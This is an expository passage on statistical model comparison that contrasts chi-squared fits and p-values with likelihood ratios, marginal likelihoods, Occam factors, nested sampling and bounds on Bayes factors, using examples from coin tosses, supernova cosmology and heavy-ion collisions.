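A defender of chi-squared can reply that Pearson's approximation should not have been used here, because the edge's expected count of 0.058 is far below Fisher's minimum of 5. Press (2005), in *“What Is Better Than Chi-Square?” and Related Koans*, explains that a class with a small expected count contributes the right amount to χ² on average, but with the wrong variance. For the edge under model A, his formula gives a variance of about 19, compared with the 2 assumed in the chi-squared approximation.

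Under A, the probability of at least one edge landing in 29 tosses is 1 − 0.998²⁹, or 0.056. Every such result has a χ² of 15.33 or more, and almost no result without an edge landing does, so the exact p-value is also 0.056. The p-value from the chi-squared curve was about 120 times too small. The exact p-value under B, found in the same way, is 0.0025.

The coin example shows that the model with the lower χ² can be far less probable, even when neither model has adjustable parameters. It doesn't show that a goodness-of-fit test must prefer the wrong model, because with exact p-values A passes at the 5% level and B fails. But even the exact p-values don't measure how strongly the data favour A, since they differ by a factor of 23 while the likelihoods differ by a factor of 480.

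Exact calculation doesn't fix every such problem. Perkins, Tygert and Ward (2011), in *Chi-square and classical exact tests often wildly misreport significance*, consider 20 draws, 15 in one class and 5 in another. Their model gives each of these classes a probability of 1/4 and spreads the remaining 1/2 evenly over many other classes, all empty in the data. Half the draws should have fallen in those other classes, so the model is plainly wrong. Yet as the number of empty classes grows, the simulated p-values for both χ² and G² approach 1. When the expected count in each class is tiny, a typical data set from the model also differs greatly from the expected counts, so the real data don't look unusual.

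A rival to that model allows only the first two classes, each with probability 1/2. Each of the 20 draws is twice as probable under the rival, so the likelihood ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million, however many empty classes there are. But an analyst has to think of the rival before making this comparison. Perkins and colleagues use goodness-of-fit tests instead, and recommend also looking at the root-mean-square difference between observed and predicted frequencies, which doesn't divide by small probabilities. This measure detects the fault in their example, but it can miss faults in rare classes. In one of their invented tables, it gives a p-value of 0.13, where χ² gives 0.0015.

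The χ² values for the coin also depend on how the analyst divides the outcomes. The blog post splits each of the three outcomes into two equally probable halves, with counts of 7, 7, 7, 7, 0 and 1. A's χ² rises from 15.33 to 32.6, but B's only from 11.66 to 11.76. The difference in ψ is still 26.85, because the split multiplies the probability of any sequence of tosses by the same factor, 1/2²⁹, under both models. The new test has 5 degrees of freedom instead of 2 and also checks whether the two halves of each outcome are equally common, so the change in χ² isn't necessarily a defect. But both models give the halves equal probability, so this check has no bearing on the choice between them.

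A likelihood ratio of 480 in favor of A over B does not make A true. Suppose Ms C thinks the coin is somewhat thicker and gives the edge a probability of 0.02 and heads and tails 0.49 each. The data are 6 times as probable under her model as under A. With equal priors on all three models, A's probability is 14%, compared with 99.8% when B was the only alternative.

### The term chi-squared leaves out

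For measurements with normal errors, the previous section took the likelihood to be proportional to e^(−χ²/2). That holds only while the errors stay fixed. The full likelihood multiplies together one normal curve for each of the N measurements:

L = Π [1 / (σᵢ √(2π))] e^(−(yᵢ − fᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²)

Taking logarithms and multiplying by −2 gives

−2 ln L = χ² + Σ ln σᵢ² + N ln 2π

The last term is a constant. χ² omits the middle term, which is needed because the area under each normal curve must be 1, so a wider curve has to be lower. (If the errors are correlated, the middle term becomes the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix.) Assuming larger errors makes large residuals less surprising, but it spreads the probability over more readings and leaves less for each. *The supernova cosmology cookbook* (2015) describes the two terms as competing, since large values of σᵢ reduce χ² and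 small values reduce the middle term.

If two models assume the same errors, the middle term cancels and the likelihood ratio is e raised to half the difference in χ². If they assume different errors, the model with the lower χ² can have the lower likelihood.

### One hundred measurements

Suppose a scientist has 100 measurements and two models with no fitted parameters. Both assume the same independent, normally distributed errors. Model 1 has a χ² of 160. A true model would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 14, so the p-value is about 0.0001. Model 2, the only rival, has a χ² of 180 and a p-value of about 0.000002.

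The likelihood ratio is e^((180 − 160)/2) = e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With equal priors, model 1 has a posterior probability of 0.99995. Yet a goodness-of-fit test rejects it at any usual significance level, because the residuals are larger than the model predicts. Its posterior probability is still high because model 2 fits the data even worse.

The fault could lie in the assumed measurement errors. Suppose the scientist keeps model 1's predictions but multiplies the variance of every error by k. This divides χ² by k, and it also divides the height of each of the 100 normal curves by √k. The likelihood changes by a factor of k⁻⁵⁰ e^(80(1 − 1/k)):

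| Error variance multiplied by | χ² | Likelihood compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 1 |
| 1.6 | 100 | 665 times higher |
| 2 | 80 | 209 times higher |
| 4 | 40 | 11,000 times lower |
| 100 | 1.6 | more than 10⁶⁵ times lower |

In the row for 4, the errors are twice as large. This lowers χ² from 160 to 40, but it also lowers the likelihood, because errors that large would usually have scattered the measurements much more widely. Choosing models only by the lowest χ² would lead to enlarging the errors without limit. A careful user of chi-squared would also notice that the scatter is too small for errors this large, because a value of 40 or less has a probability below one in ten million when the expected value is 100.

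The likelihood is highest at a multiplier of 1.6, the value that brings χ² to 100. But the scientist can only pick 1.6 after seeing that χ² is 160, so the factor of 665 overstates the evidence for the enlarged errors. A fair comparison would spread the prior over all the multipliers that seemed possible beforehand, which makes the multiplier a free parameter. Even if the scientist had given a multiplier of 1.6 one hundredth of the prior probability of the stated errors, the posterior odds would still be almost 7 to 1 in its favour.

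Scientists often have good reason to doubt the stated errors. Hogg, Bovy and Lang (2010) note in *Data analysis recipes* that real data rarely meet the requirements of standard least-squares fitting, which are normal errors of known variance along one axis and negligible errors along the other.

Astronomers face this problem with type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness they use to measure distances. These stars vary in brightness by more than the measurement errors explain, and nobody knows the size of this extra scatter in advance. *Type Ia supernova parameter estimation* (Lago, Calvão and colleagues, 2011) describes the traditional solution. The analyst leaves out the logarithmic term, guesses the extra scatter, and fits the cosmological model by minimizing χ², then adjusts the scatter until the reduced chi-squared equals 1 and fits again.

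This recipe also gives a multiplier of 1.6 for the 100 measurements. But once an analyst has scaled the errors to make χ² equal 100, that value is no evidence that the predictions are right, because Model 2 would also have a χ² of 100 with a multiplier of 1.8.

Lago and colleagues analysed one set of supernovae both ways. The full likelihood gave almost the same best-fitting cosmological parameters but tighter limits on them. The areas of the allowed regions differed by about 30% with one method of processing the supernova data, and by at most 13% with another. They recommend the full likelihood whenever the variance depends on something the analyst is estimating.

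Restoring the missing term doesn't guarantee a better answer. *The supernova cosmology cookbook* reports that, in simulations, leaving it out removed a bias in the estimated parameters, provided the extra scatter was held fixed. *Improved constraints on cosmological parameters from SNIa data* (2011) traces the problem to the supernovae's colours, which astronomers use to correct the brightness. The errors in the measured colours can be as large as the real spread of colours, which the usual formula doesn't describe. Normalizing the formula properly doesn't help if it describes the wrong process, so the paper derives a new likelihood that includes the distribution of colours. This is a reason to repair the model of the data, but it doesn't justify dropping the term in general, because without it the scientist with 100 measurements could make any model fit.

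Enlarging the errors also changes the comparison between the two sets of predictions. Suppose the scientist now considers four models, pairing each set of predictions with the stated errors and with a variance 1.6 times as large, and gives all four equal priors:

| Predictions | Error variance | χ² | Probability with two models listed | Probability with four models listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1's | As stated | 160 | 0.99995 | 0.0015 |
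| Model 2's | As stated | 180 | 0.00005 | 0.00000007 |
| Model 1's | 1.6 times larger | 100 | not listed | 0.9966 |
| Model 2's | 1.6 times larger | 112.5 | not listed | 0.0019 |

The probability of Model 1 as originally stated drops from near certainty to 0.15%, although its χ², p-value and likelihood are unchanged. Adding the two rows that use its predictions gives those predictions a probability of 99.8%. The bad fit has turned out to be mostly evidence against the stated errors. The bad fit also makes the scientist slightly less sure of the predictions, because the same difference between the two sets of predictions counts for less when the errors are larger. With the larger variance, the likelihood ratio between the two sets is about 520, down from 22,000.

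The list could still be missing a better theory. Suppose someone proposes a new theory whose predictions give a χ² of 100 with the stated errors, as a true model typically would. The data would be about 10 trillion (e³⁰) times as probable under this theory as under the original model 1, and 16 billion times as probable as under model 1 with the larger variance. If the theory made its predictions without using these measurements, it would become the most probable model on the list even if scientists had initially thought it a billion times less probable than each of the others.

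## Comparing models with adjustable parameters

Bayesian model comparison uses the average likelihood of a model with adjustable parameters over all the parameter values that seemed possible beforehand. If the scientist who enlarged the errors had used a uniform prior on multipliers from 1 to 4, the average would be about 130 times the likelihood with the stated errors. The likelihood at the best multiplier is 665 times as large as with the stated errors.

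### The marginal likelihood

For a model with parameters θ, this average is the marginal likelihood:

Z = ∫ L(θ) π(θ) dθ

L(θ) is the likelihood of the data when the parameters have the values θ, and π(θ) is the prior density of those values, meaning the prior probability per unit of θ. The integral covers every value the model allows.

Analysts use Z in two ways. When they estimate the parameters of a single model, Z is the constant that makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1:

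p(θ|D) = L(θ) π(θ) / Z

The constant Z does not affect which values of θ are most probable, so an analyst who only wants to find those values can ignore it. In model comparison, Z is the marginal likelihood P(D|M) in Bayes' theorem. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, B10 = Z1/Z0, which replaces the likelihood ratio in the formula for the posterior odds.

*Bayes in the sky* (Trotta, 2008), a review for cosmologists, treats the prior on the parameters as part of the model. Two scientists who fit the same curve with different priors are therefore testing different models and can get different values of Z from the same data.

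Z also measures how well a model predicts each data point from the ones before it. By the product rule of probability,

P(d1, d2, d3|M) = P(d1|M) × P(d2|d1, M) × P(d3|d1, d2, M)

and so on for more data. The analyst makes each prediction by averaging over the posterior that the earlier data have produced.

Suppose someone tosses a coin three times and gets three heads. A model in which the coin is fair gives this result a probability of 1/8. A second model treats the chance of heads as a parameter, θ, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. It gives the first head a probability of 1/2. That head makes high values of θ more probable, so the second head has a probability of 2/3, and the third 3/4. The product is 1/4, which is also the integral of θ³ from 0 to 1. The best-fitting value, θ = 1, would give the data a probability of 1, but nobody could have known to use it before the first toss. If the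 third toss had been tails, the second model would have given the data a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, which is less than the fair coin's 1/8.

### The Occam factor

An adjustable parameter can improve the best fit and still lower the marginal likelihood. Suppose a scientist measures a quantity θ and gets z, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. In model 0, θ is exactly 0. In model 1, θ has a uniform prior from −10 to 10.

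Under model 0, the probability density of the measurement is e^(−z²/2)/√(2π), where π is now the number 3.14. Under model 1, the prior density is 1/20 throughout the range, and the likelihood is a normal curve with an area of 1. As long as z is well inside the range, Z1 is therefore 1/20. Dividing one by the other gives

B10 = (√(2π)/20) e^(z²/2)

| Measurement z | p-value under model 0 | Density under model 0 | Density under model 1 | B10 |
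|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.054 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.0044 | 0.05 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 0.00006 | 0.00013 | 0.05 | 374 |

Model 1 always fits perfectly, because θ can equal z. Its χ² is 0, while that of model 0 is z². But at z = 2, where a test at the 5% level would reject model 0, the Bayes factor slightly favours model 0. At z = 3, the Bayes factor is 11 to 1 in favour of model 1. If the two models were equally probable beforehand, model 0 then has a probability of 8%.

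The formula for B10 has two factors. The exponential is the ratio of the best likelihoods, which is 7.4 at z = 2. The other, √(2π)/20 or 0.125, is the Occam factor, named after William of Ockham, who held that explanations should not be more elaborate than necessary. Knuth, Habeck and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection*, write the marginal likelihood as the maximum likelihood multiplied by this factor. For an even prior on one parameter, the factor is the effective width of the likelihood divided by the width of the prior. Here the data narrow θ from a range of 20 to an effective width of 2.5, so seven-eighths of Model 1's prior probability was on values that the data have ruled out.

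This penalty arises automatically because the probabilities of all possible measurements must add up to 1. Model 1 spreads that probability over a range of about 20, so its density is only 0.05 at each point, while model 0 concentrates it near zero. For the same reason, a prior twice as wide would halve B10.

### Fit minus information

The marginal likelihood can also be split into the average fit and the amount learned about the parameters. Bayes' theorem for the parameters can be rearranged as Z = L(θ) π(θ) / p(θ|D). Taking logarithms gives

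ln Z = ln L(θ) − ln [p(θ|D) / π(θ)]

This holds at every value of θ, so it also holds for the average over the posterior:

ln Z = (posterior average of ln L) − (information gained from prior to posterior)

The information gained is the average of ln(posterior/prior), called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the posterior equals the prior, and it grows as the data confine the parameters to a smaller part of the prior range.

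For model 1, the posterior average of ln L is −1.42 and the information gained is 1.58, whatever the value of z. Subtracting the second from the first gives ln Z = −3.00, the logarithm of 1/20. Model 0 has no adjustable parameter, so its ln Z equals ln L, which is −2.92 at z = 2 and −5.42 at z = 3.

At z = 2, the average fit of model 1 is better by 1.50, but the information penalty is 1.58, so model 0 is ahead by 0.08. At z = 3, the advantage in fit is 4.00 and the penalty is still 1.58, so model 1 is ahead by 2.42, which is the logarithm of 11.3.

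The penalty therefore depends on how much of the prior range the data rule out, and counting parameters can be misleading about its size. If model 1 had a second parameter with no effect on the measurement, averaging over it would leave Z unchanged. Trotta gives the example of a signal A(1 + θ cos(t + δ)), which has three parameters. If the oscillation is too weak to detect above the noise, the data constrain little besides A, and the model effectively has one parameter.

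Two models can therefore have equal marginal likelihoods for different reasons. The extra parameter may improve the fit just enough to offset its penalty, or the data may not constrain it at all. Trotta distinguishes the two cases using the Bayesian complexity, which is the posterior average of χ² minus χ² at the best estimate. For model 1 this is 1 − 0 = 1, so the data constrain one parameter. An unconstrained parameter adds nothing to the complexity. Cosmologists have used this measure to work out how many dark energy parameters the data can support.

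### Two peaks or a series of waves

A dispute in nuclear physics shows how the Occam factor works with real data. When gold nuclei collide at high energy, they can produce thousands of particles. Physicists measure the angles around the beam between pairs of these particles, and some angles are more common than others. One explanation is that particles emerge in jets, often two at a time in opposite directions. Another is that the collision makes a dense liquid of quarks and gluons, whose flow leaves wave-like patterns in the angles.

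*Optimal modeling of 1D azimuth correlations in the context of Bayesian inference* (De Kock, Eggers and Trainor, 2015) compares formulas associated with the two explanations. The data came from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States and were reduced to 11 independent points for each class of collision. The basic model has a peak at zero angle and a broader one on the opposite side. Its three parameters are the height and width of the first peak and the height of the second. The rival formula is a Fourier series, a sum of cosine waves with adjustable heights. The paper also tests adding cosines to the basic model.

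χ² never rises when an analyst adds a cosine to the series. Eggers, de Kock and Trainor (2015), in *Bayesian model comparison for one-dimensional azimuthal correlations in 200 GeV AuAu collisions*, a shorter account of the same work, report that choosing among the series by χ² alone would lead to nine or more cosines for 11 data points. The marginal likelihood is highest with four.

The table compares that series with two other models for the most head-on collisions. The penalty is −2 times the logarithm of the Occam factor. Adding it to χ² gives −2 ln Z, apart from a constant that is the same for every model.

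| Model | Parameters | χ² | Degrees of freedom | p-value | Penalty | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two peaks | 3 | 12.5 | 8 | 0.13 | 28 | 80% |
| Two peaks and one more cosine | 4 | 9.7 | 7 | 0.21 | 34 | 15% |
| Four cosines | 4 | about 9 | 7 | 0.25 | about 42 | under 1% |

The probabilities assume that all the models in the study were equally probable beforehand. χ², reduced chi-squared and the p-value all rank the four-cosine model first and the two-peak model last, but the marginal likelihood reverses the order. None of the p-values is low enough to reject a model. The extra cosine lowers χ² by 2.8 but raises the penalty by 6, which makes the larger model about one-fifth as probable as the smaller one.

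A careful classical analyst might not choose the larger model either. The two-peak model is nested in the one with an extra cosine, and a drop of 2.8 in χ² for one parameter has a p-value of 0.09, so a likelihood ratio test would not reject the two-peak model at the 5% level. That test can't compare two peaks with four cosines, because neither model is a special case of the other. Marginal likelihoods can be compared for any two models of the same data, and here their ratio is 360 to 1 in favour of the two peaks.

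Two of the models in the table have four parameters but very different penalties. In both, the prior range for the height of each cosine is 1/3. In the four-cosine series, the data fix each height to within about 0.0007. In the model that combines cosines with a peak, the typical error is about 0.01, because a change in one part of the formula can partly offset a change in another. A larger share of the prior range therefore remains compatible with the data, so the penalty is smaller.

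In the most glancing collisions, De Kock and colleagues expected a series of two cosines to be more probable than the two-peak model, because it described the signal with one fewer parameter. Instead, the two-peak model was 3.3 times as probable, which they call "a major surprise".

The marginal likelihood can favour a model with more parameters. In a class of collisions between the two extremes, it favours the model with two peaks and a cosine over the model with two peaks alone by 187 to 1. The larger model has a χ² of 16.5 with 7 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.02. A goodness-of-fit test at the 5% level would therefore reject this model, even though it is the most probable one on the list.

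These odds depend on the prior probabilities given to the models and the prior ranges given to their parameters. The two-peak formula came from earlier fits to a more detailed version of the same data, so its good fit is not surprising, and giving all the models equal priors does not allow for this. If the prior range for each cosine were 1/5, the lowest value considered in the study, the odds against four cosines would fall from 360 to about 80.

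The odds of 360 to 1 count against four cosines with freely adjustable heights, and much less directly against the flow interpretation, on which Eggers and colleagues say their results "cast serious doubt". A theory of flow that predicted the heights of the cosines would have much narrower priors, and so a smaller penalty. Trainor argued again in *Manifestations of minimum-bias dijets in high-energy nuclear collisions* (2017) that a Fourier series predicts nothing because it can describe any distribution. This is true of a series with as many terms as data points, but four cosines can't fit every set of 11 points.

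χ² and the marginal likelihood often agree on the best model. De Kock, Eggers and Csörgő (2012), in *From χ² to Bayesian model comparison and Levy expansions of Bose-Einstein correlations*, fitted seven formulas to 100 data points from collisions between electrons and positrons. Both methods ranked the same six-parameter formula first and the same two formulas last. But two others had the same reduced chi-squared, 0.97, and the one with five parameters was 5,800 times as probable as the one with six. The paper puts this down to larger uncertainties in the six-parameter fit. By its own formula, however, smaller uncertainties are what increase the penalty, because they mean that the data have ruled out more of the prior.

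### Approximating the integral

Both of these studies used the Laplace approximation to calculate Z. The analyst finds the peak of the likelihood multiplied by the prior, and replaces the real shape around it with a normal curve that has the same height and curvature. The area under a normal curve has a simple formula, so for k parameters

Z ≈ L(θ̂) π(θ̂) (2π)^(k/2) √(det C)

where θ̂ is the location of the peak and C is the covariance matrix of the parameters, which describes their errors and how they vary together. With one parameter, √(det C) is just its standard error. In the example with one measurement, the formula gives 0.399 × 0.05 × 2.507 × 1 = 0.05, which is the correct answer because the likelihood there really is a normal curve.

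The approximation can be badly wrong if the likelihood has several peaks or a long tail, or if its peak lies at the edge of the prior range. De Kock, Eggers and Csörgő consider it good when there are at least 20 data points per parameter. The gold collision data have only 11 points for three or more parameters, far fewer than that. But the approximation is exact for linear models with normal errors when the edges of the prior don't matter. In the two-peak model, only one parameter, the width of the first peak, enters nonlinearly.

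The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is a rougher version of the same approximation:

BIC = −2 ln L_max + k ln N

Here L_max is the maximum likelihood and N is the number of data points. The model with the lowest BIC is preferred. The formula follows from the Laplace approximation because, in large samples, the error of each parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Each parameter then multiplies Z by a factor proportional to 1/√N, which adds ln N to −2 ln Z. BIC omits everything that stays constant as N grows, including the prior on the parameters.

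Those omitted terms can decide the result. For the gold collisions, BIC is 19.7 for the two peaks, 19.3 with the extra cosine and about 18.6 for the four cosines, leaving out a constant common to all three. The marginal likelihood ranks them in the opposite order. BIC adds ln 11, or 2.4, for each parameter, whereas the full calculation adds about 10 for each cosine in the series. Trotta notes that BIC is a better approximation when the prior contains about as much information as a single data point, and the priors for the cosines were much vaguer than that. Unlike the marginal likelihood, BIC also penalises parameters that the data don't constrain.

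If one model is nested in the other, the analyst may not need to calculate either integral. Trotta describes the Savage–Dickey density ratio, which applies if the two models have the same priors on their shared parameters and the prior on the extra parameter is independent of them. The Bayes factor for the simpler model is then the posterior density of the extra parameter at its fixed value in the simpler model, divided by the prior density there. In the example with z = 2, the posterior density at θ = 0 is 0.054 and the prior density is 0.05, so the ratio is 1.08, or 1/0.93, as before.

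### Nested sampling

When the likelihood has an awkward shape, analysts use simulation. Dividing each parameter's range into steps soon becomes impossible as parameters are added, since ten steps for each of 20 parameters gives 10²⁰ combinations. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard way to simulate a posterior, visits parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability, but in its usual form it doesn't give Z. *Nested Sampling for General Bayesian Computation* (Skilling, 2006) introduced a method designed to calculate Z directly.

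The idea is to put the parameter values in order of likelihood. Skilling illustrates this with a grid of 16 cells, each with a sixteenth of the prior probability and its own likelihood, from 0 to 30. Z is the average of the 16 likelihoods, which is 15 whatever order the cells come in. If we arrange them from highest to lowest, the likelihood becomes a steadily falling function of a single variable X, the share of the prior that has a higher likelihood. The integral over all the parameters becomes an area under one curve:

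Z = ∫₀¹ L(X) dX

In a real problem, nobody can sort all the parameter values, so the program estimates X as it goes along:

1. Draw N sets of parameter values at random from the prior. These are the live points.
2. Find the live point with the lowest likelihood. At step i, call that likelihood Lᵢ.
3. Estimate the share of the prior with a likelihood above Lᵢ as Xᵢ = e^(−i/N), starting from X₀ = 1.
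4. Add Lᵢ × (Xᵢ₋₁ − Xᵢ), the area of a thin strip under the curve, to the running total for Z.
5. Replace the point with a new one, drawn at random from the part of the prior where the likelihood is above Lᵢ.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the remaining volume can add very little. Then add the average likelihood of the surviving live points multiplied by that volume.

Step 3 works because the live points are scattered evenly over the remaining prior volume. Removing the worst of N points cuts off about 1/N of that volume on average. The software package *dynesty* (2019) uses 500 live points by default, so each step removes about 0.2% of the remaining volume, and 500 steps reduce it to about 37% of its starting size.

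The program calculates the likelihoods exactly but estimates the volumes, and *aeons* (2023) identifies these estimates as the main source of uncertainty in Z. Skilling's error estimate uses H, the information gained from prior to posterior. Most of the posterior lies at a volume of around e^(−H), so the program takes about NH steps to reach it. That number varies randomly by about √(NH), and each step changes ln X by about 1/N, so the error in ln Z is about √(H/N).

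In the example with one measurement, H is 1.58, so 500 live points would give Z to within about 6%. Skilling's test case has ten parameters, and the posterior takes up only about 6 parts in 10¹⁵ of the prior, so random draws from the prior would almost never find it. The correct ln Z is −37.81 and H is 32.8. A run with a single live point gave −42.7 ± 5.5, which is too low by 0.9 standard errors. With 500 live points, the standard error would be about 0.26. Quadrupling the number of live points halves the error but takes about four times as many steps.

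This error estimate assumes that every new point is a fair draw from the restricted prior. Martino and Llorente (2026), in *Nested Sampling*, argue that making such draws can be even harder than sampling from the posterior. Programs have to approximate them. Knuth and colleagues describe MultiNest, which surrounds clusters of live points with ellipsoids and draws new points from inside them. They limit it to problems with tens of parameters, and warn that the ellipsoids may miss part of the region of high likelihood. If that happens, Z can be wrong by much more than √(H/N).

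The analyst also cannot be certain when to stop the program. A common rule is to stop when the live points could add only a small fraction to the total. Skilling acknowledges that this rule could miss a tiny region of enormous likelihood unless the analyst can calculate an upper limit on the likelihood. Nested sampling still made many comparisons practical. Trotta reported in 2008 that it needed about 100,000 likelihood calculations for a typical problem in cosmology, compared with up to 10 million for the previously preferred method.

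### Describing a Bayes factor in words

Scientists often translate Bayes factors into words with a scale named after Jeffreys. Trotta's version, which is common in cosmology, is:

| ln of the Bayes factor | Odds if the priors are equal | Probability of the favoured model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below about 3 to 1 | Below 75% | Inconclusive |
| 1 to 2.5 | About 3 to 1 up to 12 to 1 | 75% to 92% | Weak |
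| 2.5 to 5 | About 12 to 1 up to 150 to 1 | 92% to 99.3% | Moderate |
| Above 5 | Above about 150 to 1 | Above 99.3% | Strong |

On this scale, the measurement at z = 2 is inconclusive. The measurement at z = 3 has a p-value of 0.0027 under model 0, but it is only weak evidence for model 1, just short of moderate. In the most head-on gold collisions, there is weak evidence against adding a cosine to the two peaks and strong evidence against replacing the peaks with four cosines.

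The thresholds are conventions, like the 0.05 threshold for p-values, and labels such as "moderate" describe only how much the odds change. The buyer's reading of 103 grams is moderate evidence that the bar weighs 104 grams, but if mix-ups are rare enough, it still probably weighs 100 grams.

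## How much a small p-value can count against a model

In the example with one measurement, a result two standard errors from zero had a p-value of 0.046, yet the Bayes factor slightly favoured the model that fixed the parameter at zero. The alternative model had a wide prior. With a narrower one, the same result would have counted more against the fixed model, but only up to a limit, which is low for a p-value near 0.05.

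### The worst case for the null

Suppose model 0, the null hypothesis, fixes a value, and a measurement lies z standard errors from it. Model 1 allows other values, and the analyst may choose any prior for them. Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963), in *Bayesian statistical inference for psychological research*, showed that the prior that counts most heavily against the null puts all its probability on the measured value. The Bayes factor B10 is then e^(z²/2). At p = 0.05, z is 1.96 and the Bayes factor is 6.8. If the two models were equally probable beforehand, the null still has a probability of 13%.

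Nobody could honestly choose that prior, because it requires knowing the result in advance. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, worked out the limits for more reasonable priors. If the prior must be symmetric about zero, the one that counts most against the null puts half the probability at the observed value and half at the same distance on the other side of zero. The half on the opposite side from the observed value contributes almost nothing, so the limit drops to 3.4. That prior still favours two particular values. If the prior may never rise with distance from zero, the limit is 2.4.

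For normal priors centred on zero, the limit takes a few lines to derive. Let the prior have variance v, measured in squared standard errors. Under model 1, z then has a normal distribution with variance 1 + v, and

B10 = e^((z²/2) × v/(1 + v)) / √(1 + v)

B10 is largest when 1 + v = z², where it equals e^((z² − 1)/2)/z, or 2.1 at z = 1.96. If z is below 1, no normal prior makes B10 greater than 1.

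| Priors allowed under model 1 | Highest odds against the null at p = 0.05 | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 6.8 | 28 | 225 |
| Symmetric about zero | 3.4 | 14 | 113 |
| Symmetric and never rising away from zero | 2.4 | 8.2 | 55 |
| Normal, centred on zero | 2.1 | 6.5 | 42 |

An analyst with a p-value of 0.05 could bring the null's probability down to 5% by giving it a prior probability of only 15% and choosing the symmetric prior least favorable to it. Berger and Sellke doubt that this would convince anyone.

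The odds are so modest because a p-value of 0.05 covers all results at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the actual result is the least extreme of them. Berger and Sellke compare this to a scale that sometimes sticks at 100 and flashes a light when it does. If heavy objects count against the null, a stuck scale is stronger evidence against it than a true reading of 100, because the real weight could be anything above 100. Someone who knows only that z is at least 1.96 could reasonably give the null a probability as low as 4.8%, but not someone who knows that z is exactly 1.96.

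In Colquhoun's simulation, half of all drugs worked, and 26% of barely significant results came from useless drugs. That is close to the lowest share possible with symmetric priors, which is about 23%.

### A limit that needs only the p-value

Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, derived a limit that doesn't depend on the form of the measurement. They treat the p-value itself as the data. If the null is true, p-values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so their density is 1 everywhere. If it is false, small p-values should be more common. A simple family of densities with this property is

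f(p) = ξ p^(ξ − 1), where 0 < ξ ≤ 1

When ξ (xi) is 1, this is the even distribution. Smaller values of ξ pile up the p-values near zero. The Bayes factor in favour of the null, B01, is 1/f(p), so the worst case for the null is the ξ that makes f(p) largest. The logarithm of f(p) is ln ξ + (ξ − 1) ln p, and its slope with respect to ξ is 1/ξ + ln p. The slope is zero at ξ = −1/ln p. Because p^(−1/ln p) equals 1/e, substituting this value gives

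B01 ≥ −e p ln p, for p < 1/e

When the p-value is above 1/e, or about 0.37, the best ξ is 1 and the p-value is no evidence against the null. Averaging over a prior on ξ cannot give stronger evidence against the null than the best single ξ, so the limit also holds for any such prior. *From p-Values to Posterior Probabilities of Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Vovk had proposed the formula in 1993.

| p-value | Highest odds against the null | Lowest probability of the null, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
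|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 to 1 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 8 to 1 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 0.005 | 14 to 1 | 0.067 | 0.39 |
| 0.001 | 53 to 1 | 0.018 | 0.14 |

Sellke and colleagues prove the same limit for a much wider class of densities than this family. Consider the p-values that fall below some cutoff under the alternative. The limit holds if they meet a condition slightly stronger than requiring that the share below half the cutoff not fall as the cutoff shrinks. The results are also very close to those for symmetric priors whose density never increases with distance from zero.

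Sellke and colleagues also interpret the 0.29 without assigning the null a prior probability. An analyst can replace the single error rate for all rejections with the error rate among results that have the same strength of evidence as the one observed. For the alternatives in the family above, that rate is at least 0.29 when p = 0.05.

The formula gives an upper bound on the evidence against the model, and for most alternatives the evidence is well below that bound. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) points out that a low bound is therefore more informative than a high one. At p = 0.05 the evidence must be weak, but at p = 0.001 it could be anything up to 53 to 1.

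The evidence for a rival theory that makes a specific prediction can exceed the formula's limit. At p = 0.01 the limit is 8 to 1, but if a rival had predicted exactly the observed value in advance, the data would be 28 times as probable under the rival as under the null. The limit doesn't apply in this case because a rival that predicts a single value far from the null doesn't meet the formula's condition on small p-values.

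Sellke and colleagues recommend their formula for checks of fit in which the analyst has no alternative in mind. They tested it on alternatives in which every measurement may be off by a random amount of unknown typical size. At p = 0.05, the highest odds against the model were 2.0 to 1 for one measurement, 2.5 to 1 for six and 2.7 to 1 for thirty. In the earlier example of 100 measurements with a χ² of 160, the p-value is about 0.00013 and the formula gives maximum odds of about 300 to 1. That is close to the 360 to 1 or so from an alternative of this kind with the best possible even prior on the variance. But the new theory, with a χ² of 100, made the same data 10 trillion times as probable as the original model did. A bad fit can therefore be far stronger evidence for a theory that predicted the data than for the vague idea that something is wrong.

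### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

These ceilings don't depend on the sample size, but the actual Bayes factor does. With enough data, the Bayes factor can strongly favor the null even when the p-value is 0.05.

Suppose a scientist makes n observations, each with standard deviation σ, to test whether their true mean is zero. Under the alternative, the mean has a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the same spread as a single observation. The standard error of the average is σ/√n, so the prior variance v is n squared standard errors. Putting this into the formula for normal priors and inverting it gives

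B01 = √(1 + n) × e^(−(z²/2) × n/(n + 1))

Now keep z at 1.96, so that p = 0.05 throughout:

| Observations | Estimated effect, in units of σ | B01 | Probability of the null at equal priors | p-value at which B01 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.0085 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 15 | 0.94 | 0.0024 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0020 | 146 | 0.993 | 0.0002 |

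In every row, the data are 6.8 times as probable under the best-fitting effect as under the null. The Occam factor changes between rows because a larger sample rules out more of the values that the alternative allowed.

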